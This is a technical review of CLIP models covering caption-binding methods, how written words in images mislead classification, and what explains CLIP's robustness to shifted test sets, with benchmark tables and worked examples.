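NegCLIP gained 38 points at picking the original COCO caption over scrambled versions, but only 13 on SugarCrepe's swap tests. The scrambled captions resemble NegCLIP's training examples and are often detectable from the text alone. When Hsieh and colleagues retested methods like NegCLIP on SugarCrepe, they found that earlier benchmarks had greatly overestimated the improvements.

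Part of the gain on SugarCrepe may also come from training on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's photographs. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP's matrix on web captions from CC3M instead, accuracy on swaps was 68%, still 6 points better than ordinary CLIP. The correction therefore carries over to new data, but the gain is much smaller than on coloured shapes.

Training on swaps does not help with every kind of structure, and it can lower accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' tests, NegCLIP scored 31.4% on the multiple-choice negation questions for COCO, compared with 39.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. On the VOC2007 version, NegCLIP scored 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 38.3% for OpenAI's model. NegCLIP also did no better than OpenAI's model at binding colours to shapes in CLEVR scenes, where both scored below chance. LABCLIP did slightly worse than CLIP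 at classifying single objects, possibly because its matrix favours binding over general recognition.

### Scoring patches instead of a single vector

A CLIP image encoder also produces a vector for each patch, and the text encoder produces one for each token. Comparing these vectors could show whether "red" describes the same part of the picture as "car", but this can fail because a word's vector also contains information about the words around it. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", where the vector for "red" can match patches of the cylinder. Their method adjusts the vectors for objects and attributes before comparing them with patches.

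In Song and colleagues' BindCLIP, words compete for image patches. Each word has a certain amount of weight to distribute over the patches, and each patch can receive only a limited amount. If weight from "red" goes to the patches that show the car, those patches have less capacity left for "blue". The method compares two candidate captions at once and gives each half of the total weight, so the longer caption has no advantage. A small scoring module, trained on COCO pairs, combines the resulting matches with CLIP's usual similarity. The encoders stay unchanged.

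With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, BindCLIP's gains were modest. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.5% on ARO's attributes and from 53.8% to 57.2% on its relations. On SugarCrepe's attribute swaps it rose from 62.3% to 65.5%, but the uncertainty interval for this gain includes zero. On What'sUp, which shows the same objects in different arrangements, BindCLIP matched both arrangements correctly for 17 of 410 pairs, compared with 4 for ordinary CLIP.

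Song and colleagues tested what the matching contributes by keeping each word's and patch's total weight but removing the information about which word went with which patch. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on ARO's relations and rose by 0.9 on its attributes. The matching therefore seems to help with where things are, and the small gain on attributes must come from other parts of the method.

Scoring patches also makes CLIP less efficient. An ordinary ViT-L/14 model stores 768 numbers per image and can compare them with any caption using one dot product. BindCLIP uses 192 numbers for each of 576 patches at each of two layers, which is 288 times as many. It also has to compute a new matching for every pair of candidate captions.

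## Why written words in an image can override what it shows

An image can contain a concept as an object or as a written word, and CLIP models often respond to both in the same way. In the best-known example, from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) attached wrong handwritten labels to common objects. OpenAI's CLIP classified an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident in this answer than it had been in the right one. In a replication by Noever and Noever (2021), *Reading Isn't Believing*, the model classified an apple labeled "bee" as a bee with over 98% confidence. Because CLIP's logit scale is large, a small lead in similarity is enough to produce such high confidence.

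### Multimodal neurons

A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is a number that rises when the input contains certain features. A multimodal neuron responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of words. Goh and colleagues found many of them in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet image encoders. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man costumes, comic drawings of the character and the printed word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in an older image classifier responded to photographed faces but not to drawings or text.

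Writing in an image can change its classification by activating these neurons. One responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog raises the score for "piggy bank". To measure how often this happens, Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The word "trash" changed the model's answer to "waste container" for 95.4% of them. The rates for three other texts were between 36% and 62%. The team had searched for texts that worked well, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for an average word.

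Goh and colleagues compare these errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming a word's ink colour when the word names a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. CLIP can't spend longer on a harder image, and it made a great many errors on the same task.

### Captions that repeat the text in an image

CLIP's contrastive loss rewards reading whenever a caption repeats words from its image, although OpenAI did not set out to teach CLIP to read. If a batch contains dozens of book covers, for instance, CLIP can match each cover to its caption by reading the title, but not just by recognising that the image shows a book.

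Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common such captions are. They ran a text-recognition model on nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images and compared the words it found with the captions. They did the same for 9.2 million images from CC12M:

| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images that contain text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words that also appear in the image | 15.4% | 6.2% |
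| The same, allowing for misread letters | 30.5% | 16.8% |

In LAION-2B, a third of all images contain at least one written word that exactly matches a word in their caption. Among images that contain text, the share is 61%, although the figure in the paper's introduction is above 90%.

LAION's filter probably raised these numbers, because it kept the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly. To test how much the score depends on text, Lin and colleagues removed the writing from images and filled the gaps from the surroundings. The average similarity to the caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Doing the same to randomly placed areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. The threshold for entering LAION-2B was 0.28, so repeated words could have raised many pairs above it. CC12M's filtering did not use CLIP, which may be why its captions repeat less text, but the two datasets also differ in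 other ways.

Lin and colleagues then trained models from scratch on different selections of 12 million LAION-2B pairs and tested them on ImageNet:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Only images without text | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The models trained only on images with text were better at matching a picture of a word to that word, but much worse at recognising objects. Smaller runs used 3 million pairs in which every image contained text, and varied how much of that text the captions repeated. A ResNet-50 reached 19.3% when the captions repeated none of the text, close to the 20.4% it reached with a random selection of pairs. It reached 3.1% when at least 30% of the words in each caption also appeared in the image, and 1.2% when all of them did. Text in the images therefore did little harm unless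 the captions repeated it. Other factors may explain some of the loss, since captions with more repetition were also shorter, and many text-heavy images are posters, advertisements or slides that show few everyday objects.

Lin and colleagues also trained a model on 107 million pairs from which they had removed images with detected text. Its average similarity between pictures of words and the words themselves was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. But raw similarities are hard to compare between models, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether the new model makes fewer mistakes on objects with wrong written labels.

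### The size of the effect in released models

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such mistakes, *SCAM*. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. In a second version of each photograph, they covered the word with the note's colour. The model has to choose between two labels, the object and the written word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

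Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 points lower when the word was visible. The models differed widely:

| Model | Training data | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI's | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 96.5% | 60.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16, 384 pixels | WebLI | 99.7% | 87.3% |
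| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool, medium | 88.1% | 89.8% |

When the only options were the written word and the object, OpenAI's larger model chose the word about twice as often. This two-way test makes the effect easy to measure, but in an ordinary classification task, a written word would matter less if it matched none of the classes.

The number of parameters had no clear relation to the drop in accuracy. Smaller patches generally made models more vulnerable, perhaps because they make small writing easier to read. The CommonPool model in the last row shows no drop, but it is the weakest at recognising objects, and it may be unaffected by written words only because it has not learned to read them.

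Training data affects how much a visible word misleads a model, even among models that recognise the objects equally well. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on the large version of CommonPool. Both scored about 98% with the word covered, but with it visible, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 88.7% and the one trained on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP scored 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat text in the image. Filtering also changes the mix of images and how well the model learns overall, so repeated text may not explain the whole difference.

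### Where the image encoder reads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced written words through the layers of five OpenCLIP vision transformers. These encoders process the image patches along with an extra class token, whose final vector becomes the image embedding. Information about the image reaches this token through attention heads. Each layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights.

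The team added the name of a wrong class to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At every layer, they trained one linear probe on the class token to predict the object and another to predict the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the layers, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the final layer in every model. The test used only 100 class names in three fonts, so it doesn't show that CLIP can read arbitrary text this well.

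To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. They gave each head *h* the score

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{p\in W(x)}A_{h,p}(x)}{\sum_{p}A_{h,p}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,p}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch *p* of image *x*, and *W*(*x*) is the set of patches with text. A head scores highly if most of its attention to the image falls on the writing. Only a few heads had very high scores, and in ViT-B all of these were in the second half of the network. The highest-scoring head also attended more strongly to ordinary photographs that happened to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

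The team then went through the heads from the highest score down and stopped them from writing to the class token. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy on images with wrong words, and ended the search before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full point. The table shows the results on test images. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of the unchanged model after a text detector had found the words and the team had blurred them:

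| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary images | Images with a wrong word | Wrong word blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

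Blurring removes the word but still leaves part of the picture hidden, so the accuracy it recovers is a rough estimate of how much the word lowers accuracy. In ViT-B, switching off eight heads recovered 20 of the 22 points that blurring recovered. In ViT-G, it recovered 22 of 33, so the word must also affect that model's output through other parts of the model. Switching off the heads also raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with real handwritten notes.

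Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention of these heads without removing them. Shifting attention from the patches to the class token itself reduced the written word's influence on the answer, and shifting it towards the patches increased that influence.

The modified models lose much of their ability to read. ViT-B's accuracy at choosing the word shown in a photograph fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. This makes the models unsuitable for tasks such as recognising products by their packaging, but they suit tasks where text is a distraction, such as classifying skin lesions. On one set of lesion images, wrong labels written on the images lowered a specialised CLIP model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%.

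Later work supports the idea that a limited set of components carries information about written words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled data. Suppressing them improved results by up to 46.9% across five CLIP variants and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the vision encoders of multimodal language models helped them answer questions about images with misleading text. But Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, describe a complete fix within the encoder as an open problem.

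### Whether the object is missing or outweighed

Cai and colleagues theorize that training recovers the factors that captions express. Words in an image are such a factor when captions repeat them, so the theory predicts an embedding that records "iPod". The apple's misclassification would be a failure of recovery only if the embedding no longer recorded the apple.

Most of the evidence indicates that a model's representation of an image keeps information about the object even when the image contains wrong words. Hufe and colleagues' probes could predict the object from such images. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) subtracts the difference between a model's average representations of images with and without text. This brought accuracy back to about the level for clean images, though the test covered only six classes. Subtracting a fixed vector could not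 have restored information about the object if the writing had erased it.

The multimodal LLaVA language models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder that scored 33.9% on its own. With the word visible, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 58.0% and a 34-billion-parameter one scored 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the objects. But LLaVA uses the vectors for individual patches, and some of that information may be missing from the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions.

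An image embedding can record both an object and the word written on it and still lead to the wrong classification. Suppose "apple" is at (1, 0), "iPod" is at (0, 1), and an image of an apple labelled "iPod" is at (0.6, 0.8). The image has a similarity of 0.8 to "iPod" and 0.6 to "apple", so it is classified as an iPod. A caption that mentions both, at (0.71, 0.71), would be closer still, with a similarity of 0.99, but zero-shot classification with single class names doesn't include such a caption.

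The ideal score helps explain why the written word can get the larger weight. Suppose "iPod" appears in half the captions of images that contain the printed word, but in only 0.01% of all captions. The ratio is 5,000, and its natural logarithm is 8.5. If "apple" appears in half the captions of apple photographs and 0.1% of all captions, the ratio is 500 and the logarithm is 6.2. For a photograph of an apple labeled "iPod", a model that adds up this evidence will score "iPod" higher than "apple". This would seldom cause errors on the web, because the writing on a product or poster usually fits what the image shows. Training pairs where the two conflict are probably too rare for the model to learn which to give more weight.

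Besides giving written words too much weight, CLIP may confuse them with the objects they name, because a neuron that responds alike to a spider and to the word "spider" does not record which of them is in the image. The success of the word probes shows that other features do separate writing from objects, but classification with a short prompt such as "a photo of an iPod" may not use them. Training can also lose object information. Lin and colleagues' models trained only on images with text scored low on ImageNet, even though its ordinary test photographs usually contained no misleading word to outweigh the object.

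## What explains CLIP's accuracy on shifted test sets

CLIP models keep more of their accuracy than ImageNet classifiers do when test images differ from ImageNet in style, setting or source. Researchers disagree about whether this advantage comes from the captions, the contrastive loss or a more varied collection of training images. Comparing these explanations requires a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy, because a model that is more accurate on one test set is usually more accurate on the others too.

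### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

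To find out how large a drop is normal, the team tested 204 ImageNet models. Of these, 78 were standard models, trained on ImageNet without any technique aimed at robustness. Their accuracy on ImageNet predicted their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness is the accuracy of a model *f* on the shifted set beyond this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

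The function β comes from a straight line fitted to the standard models after converting each accuracy *p* to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder.

Suppose the fitted line subtracts 0.6 from the logit. An accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.39, so the predicted logit on the shifted set is 0.79, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68.7%. The first model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is 6.3 points. The second model scored 76% against a predicted 83.2%, so its effective robustness is −7.2 points. A model with positive effective robustness is not necessarily useful, because a change in training can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets.

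Most work on CLIP uses five shifted test sets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives the sizes of four of them:

| Test set | Contents | ImageNet classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected by nearly the same process as ImageNet's | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, toys and embroidery | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches | 1,000 |
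| ImageNet-A | 7,500 natural images that standard models misclassify | 200 |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses and places | 113 |

ImageNet-A differs from the other shifted test sets because its creators kept only images that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than that network score near chance, and scores rise steeply for better ones. A single line fits this pattern badly, so several studies leave ImageNet-A out.

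Taori and colleagues found that techniques for resisting artificial noise and blur rarely helped on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. More data did not always help, since one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below zero.

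### Results for zero-shot CLIP

CLIP's gains were much larger. OpenAI reported in its release announcement, *CLIP*, that zero-shot classification closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on standard and shifted test sets. On ImageNet-V2, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

OpenAI suggested that ordinary classifiers rely on patterns peculiar to the benchmark they train on, which a zero-shot model cannot learn. To test this, it fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve. Training on ImageNet labels can therefore reduce effective robustness. This result doesn't explain where CLIP's robustness came from, because a zero-shot model could also lack it.

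The highest accuracies have risen since then. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, compared recent CLIP-family models, including their own PE-Core G:

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | 78.2% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 68.9% | 55.0% | 73.6% |
| DFN, ViT-H | 84.3% | 78.3% | 93.6% | 73.3% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| EVA, 18 billion parameters | 83.9% | 78.2% | 95.6% | 74.3% | 88.9% | 83.6% |
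| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 79.8% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| PE-Core G | 85.4% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The scores on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are not directly comparable with the ImageNet column because these sets cover fewer classes. Two sets cover all 1,000 classes, and even the best models lose about 5 points on the one with new photographs and 8 to 9 on the one with sketches.

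Models trained on small public datasets are still much less accurate. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's vision transformer with Mamba, another type of sequence network. After training on CC12M, its best version averaged 35.2% accuracy on five ImageNet variants, 2 percentage points above the best transformer trained on the same data.

### Testing the causes one at a time

OpenAI's CLIP trained on far more images than an ImageNet classifier did, and those images came from a different distribution. It also learned from captions with a contrastive loss and used written prompts at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

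The amount of data was the easiest explanation to rule out. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one. More images of the same kind therefore move a model along that line without lifting it above the line.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. They trained CLIP models on the images and text, and ordinary classifiers with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and class labels. On most of the shifted sets, the two kinds of model had about the same accuracy for a given ImageNet accuracy, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. The CLIP model trained on titles, descriptions and tags together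 reached 31.5% on ImageNet but only 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Half a million captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much, so the team repeated the training with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs that does make CLIP robust. They started from an image encoder trained on the photographs alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered versions of the same image. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier's accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the image-text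 pairs reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

The contrastive loss alone did not help either. SimCLRv2 and two related methods, SimSiam and SwAV, showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet's images. Of more than a hundred prompt variations tried on a trained CLIP model, some with random words around the class name, a few raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

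Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They think captions matter indirectly, because they let researchers use varied web images without labelling them. The evidence is good for the two datasets they used. But ImageNet-Captions contains only pictures already selected as examples of 1,000 classes, so it cannot show what captions add when the images are more varied.

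### Comparing and mixing web sources

If the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness, models trained on different web sources should differ in robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 CLIP models on six such sources: YFCC, LAION, CC12M, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and RedCaps, drawn from Reddit. Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million image-caption pairs.

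None of the six training datasets was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, CC12M and Shutterstock did much better than the other three on ImageNet-R, while all six followed the same linear trend on ImageNet-V2. Whether a CLIP model is robust therefore depends on which distribution shift is being tested.

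Mixing data sources produced models that were less robust than those trained on the more robust source alone. Models trained on equal parts of YFCC and LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources, whether the total was 15 million pairs or 30 million. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly between the two. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave the same intermediate line, so this method can predict a mixture's robustness with little extra compute before anyone trains on it.

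Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes. In each dataset, one direction θ in the space of image features separates the classes, and a number *r* measures how clearly they separate relative to the noise. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the accuracies on the standard and shifted test sets, converted with the inverse of the normal distribution, which works much like the logit. For large datasets,

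$$z_2=\frac{r_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{r_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\;z_1$$

where θ is the direction in the training data, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the test sets. More training data multiplies $z_1$ and $z_2$ by the same factor, so the slope depends only on the distributions.

For example, suppose the directions for photographs and sketches are 60 degrees apart, with equal noise. A source with only photographs has a slope of cos 60°/cos 0°, or 0.5. A more varied source whose direction is midway between the two has a slope of cos 30°/cos 30°, or 1. An equal mixture of these sources has a direction 15 degrees from photographs and 45 degrees from sketches, so its slope is cos 45°/cos 15°, or about 0.73. If a model trained on each source classifies 84% of photographs correctly, the model trained only on photographs classifies 69% of sketches correctly, the one trained on the more varied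 source 84%, and the one trained on the mixture 77%.

Mixing datasets dilutes effective robustness, but a model trained on a larger mixed dataset can still be more accurate on both tests. The same simplified model predicts that filtering data with a more robust model improves the slope. This could help explain why LAION's filtering with OpenAI's CLIP works, but Nguyen and colleagues did not compare training on the filtered data with training on unfiltered pages.

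### Changes to training on fixed data

Some later results suggest that the training method also matters. Bolya and colleagues kept a set of 2.3 billion pairs and the computing budget fixed while they changed how a ViT-L/14 model trained. They report the average over ImageNet and the five shifted sets:

| Change | Gain on ImageNet | Gain in the six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 64,000 pairs instead of 32,000, and more training samples | 0.6 | 1.1 |
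| A different optimiser with a higher learning rate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Higher image resolution at the end | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A position code that extrapolates better | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Attention to combine the patches into one embedding | 0.3 | 0.9 |

They infer that better training can improve robustness more than it improves standard accuracy. But these are gains in accuracy, and a model that stays on the line can also gain more points on the shifted test than on the standard one. In the earlier example, a rise from 75.0% to 75.5% on the standard set predicts a rise of about 0.6 points on the shifted set. ImageNet-A, where accuracy climbs steeply, could raise the average gain further. The largest gains in the table exceed what the example line would predict, so they count against the view that only data matters, but measuring the size of the effect would require a fitted baseline.

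Another change, heavily cropping the training images and altering their brightness, raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. It creates new versions of the images, so it is partly a change to the data.

*CLIMP* claims a larger role for the network's design. On ImageNet-O, which tests unfamiliar objects, its models beat a transformer trained on 167 times as much data, but the best transformer in the comparison did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. *AspectCLIP* (2026) changes the loss to allow for captions that describe different aspects of an image, and reports higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose, from 35.5% to 36.8%, so some of the gain may be general improvement. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that size alone did not guarantee robustness among released models.

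### How captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that Fang and colleagues understated how much the captions and the loss contribute to robustness. They prove that, with the same images, contrastive training on detailed captions can produce a more robust model than training on labels, and they describe two ways this can happen.

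One explanation is intra-class contrasting. Suppose most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. Cows vary more in appearance than grass does, so a classifier tends to rely on the grass. A contrastive model must also match each cow photograph to its own caption rather than to the captions of other cows, which encourages it to learn what cows look like in detail.

To work through a case, give each picture two numbers. The first describes the animal and averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a variance of 1. The second describes the background and is close to 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In training, the background fits the animal 95% of the time. Xue and colleagues show that the similarity between an image and a text is approximately a weighted sum, whose weights are the covariances between features of the training images and features of their captions. For the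 prompt "cow" this gives

$$s_{\text{cow}}\approx(1+1)\cdot\text{animal}+(2\times0.95-1)\cdot\text{background}$$

and the score for "camel" is the negative of this. An untypical cow with a value of 0.5, standing on sand, scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the model answers "cow". If captions state only the kind of animal and omit the variation, the first weight falls from 2 to 1. The score becomes −0.4, and the model answers "camel".

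When nearly every training image shows an animal against a background that fits it, their theorems limit a classifier to at most 33% accuracy on test images where the background doesn't fit. The contrastive model gets 69% with detailed captions and, by the same formula, about 50% with captions that leave out how the animals vary. Describing how the backgrounds vary makes almost no difference. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' corollary that omitting an unstable attribute can help, since in both results, captions should describe the stable features fully.

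The other mechanism is inter-class feature sharing, in which captions for pictures of one class teach the model about another. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. Pictures of wolves may show bare trees in the background, but the label "wolf" doesn't include them. A caption that mentions the bare trees lets the model learn that trees don't always have green leaves.

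In the mathematical version, classes come in opposed pairs. Each pair has a defining feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a stronger accompanying feature that always agrees with it in training. Pictures of other classes contain both features in weaker form, and there the two occur independently. Take 50 pairs, an accompanying feature of size 2, and half strength in other classes. A bare tree then has a defining feature of 1 and a leaf feature of −2. The weights and scores are:

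| Captions mention | Weight on tree shape | Weight on leaves | Score for "tree" | Highest possible score for a wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every feature | 0.265 | 0.04 | 0.185 | 0.173 |
| only the class | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.06 |

Trees in the background of other pictures raise the weight the model gives to tree shape, but only if captions mention the trees. In this example, captions must mention each incidental feature about 90% of the time for the model to classify every test image correctly. Below that rate, accuracy is at most 50%. The required rate falls as the number of classes grows, to about 4% with 1,000 pairs. Web captions omit most background details, but the web covers very many kinds of things, so the mechanism could still work there.

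### How far the proofs apply

These proofs assume linear encoders and a simplified loss that adds and subtracts raw similarities, without the exponentials that give the most similar wrong captions more weight in CLIP's loss. The account of cows also assumes that a detailed caption reports an animal's exact position on the scale from camel to cow. Real captions might give its colour or breed, which is useful but less direct evidence of that position.

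Xue and colleagues first tested the theory on the task of separating handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 on coloured backgrounds. In training, 99.5% of the first group had blue backgrounds and 99.5% of the second had red. In the test set, the backgrounds were random. Artificial captions described the digit and the colour with varying precision. The contrastive model beat the classifier only when captions were specific enough about the digit, and precision about the shade of the background hardly mattered, as the theorem predicts.

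Researchers trained models on COCO and Conceptual Captions and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. At the same standard accuracy, models trained with CLIP's loss were more robust than classifiers. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced this advantage. In a separate experiment, removing comparisons between images and texts of the same class also reduced it.

The small scale of these experiments limits this evidence. To save computing time, the first two comparisons trained only a small three-layer network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, so most of the visual features came from other data. The CLIP-trained models also had lower standard accuracy, so the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on the shifted sets. Xue and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with more data but did not test this. The effect of comparisons within a class appeared only when they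 trained the encoders from scratch.

The content of the captions explains much of the apparent conflict with Fang and colleagues. In ImageNet-Captions, the text names the class for 94% of the images, but the rest of the text is often a joke, a story or a list of tags. One rocking chair has the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a description about somebody's mother. Such text seldom describes how one rocking chair differs from another, so Xue and colleagues' own theory predicts little benefit from it.

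The YFCC experiment is harder to reconcile, because a model trained on varied images with almost no language matched CLIP's robustness. The experiment also used Flickr text, so CLIP might have outperformed that model with better captions. SimCLR also compares different images of the same class, which may provide some of the contrast that Xue and colleagues attribute to captions. But SimCLR-type training on ImageNet did not produce the same robustness, so the varied images were still necessary.

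The evidence therefore favors the distribution of training images as the main cause of the large gains in released models, though detailed captions may also contribute. Testing this properly would require training large models from scratch on the same varied images, with captions that differ only in detail.

### Features of robust models

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared the insides of the image encoders of 39 models. These included 16 robust CLIP models from six training sets, versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and the non-robust CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

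Many of the robust models had outlier features, entries of the image embedding with far larger values than the rest. The team detected them with kurtosis, the average fourth power of each entry's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Normally distributed entries give a kurtosis of 3, while a 512-entry embedding with only one nonzero entry gives about 510. Kurtosis was well above 3 in many robust models and close to 3 in all the non-robust ones. When the team fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, kurtosis and effective robustness both fell.

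Outlier features could be a convenient sign of robustness, because finding them requires no shifted test images. But some robust models lack them, so their absence doesn't show that a model isn't robust. They also don't necessarily cause robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that both result from large and diverse training data. The non-robust models were all trained on ImageNet's images, so comparing them with the robust models cannot separate robustness from other effects of that dataset.

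The number of concepts an encoder represents was a poor predictor of its robustness. The team used 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, colours, materials and textures. They counted a concept as encoded if a single direction in the embedding separated images with and without it with an average precision of at least 0.9. Robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than ImageNet classifiers did, but so did non-robust CLIP models trained on Flickr titles, with or without descriptions. Adding tags lowered the count almost to the level of an ordinary classifier. Captions seem to increase the number of concepts an encoder represents without necessarily making it robust.

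Many directions encoded several concepts, which is called polysemanticity. The average ranged from 3 concepts per direction in OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16 in a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. Polysemantic directions differ from multimodal neurons that respond to both a spider and the word "spider", because those two inputs share one subject. The count is only a proxy for polysemanticity because some of the labelled concepts tend to occur in the same scenes, so one direction can separate images of either concept from other images.

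In OpenAI's vision transformers, the direction with the most influence on the model's answers responded most clearly to the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the most influential direction responded to specific scenes instead, such as a tennis court. Non-robust CLIP models also had one unusually influential direction, so having one is not a sign of robustness either.

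### Choosing the standard test set

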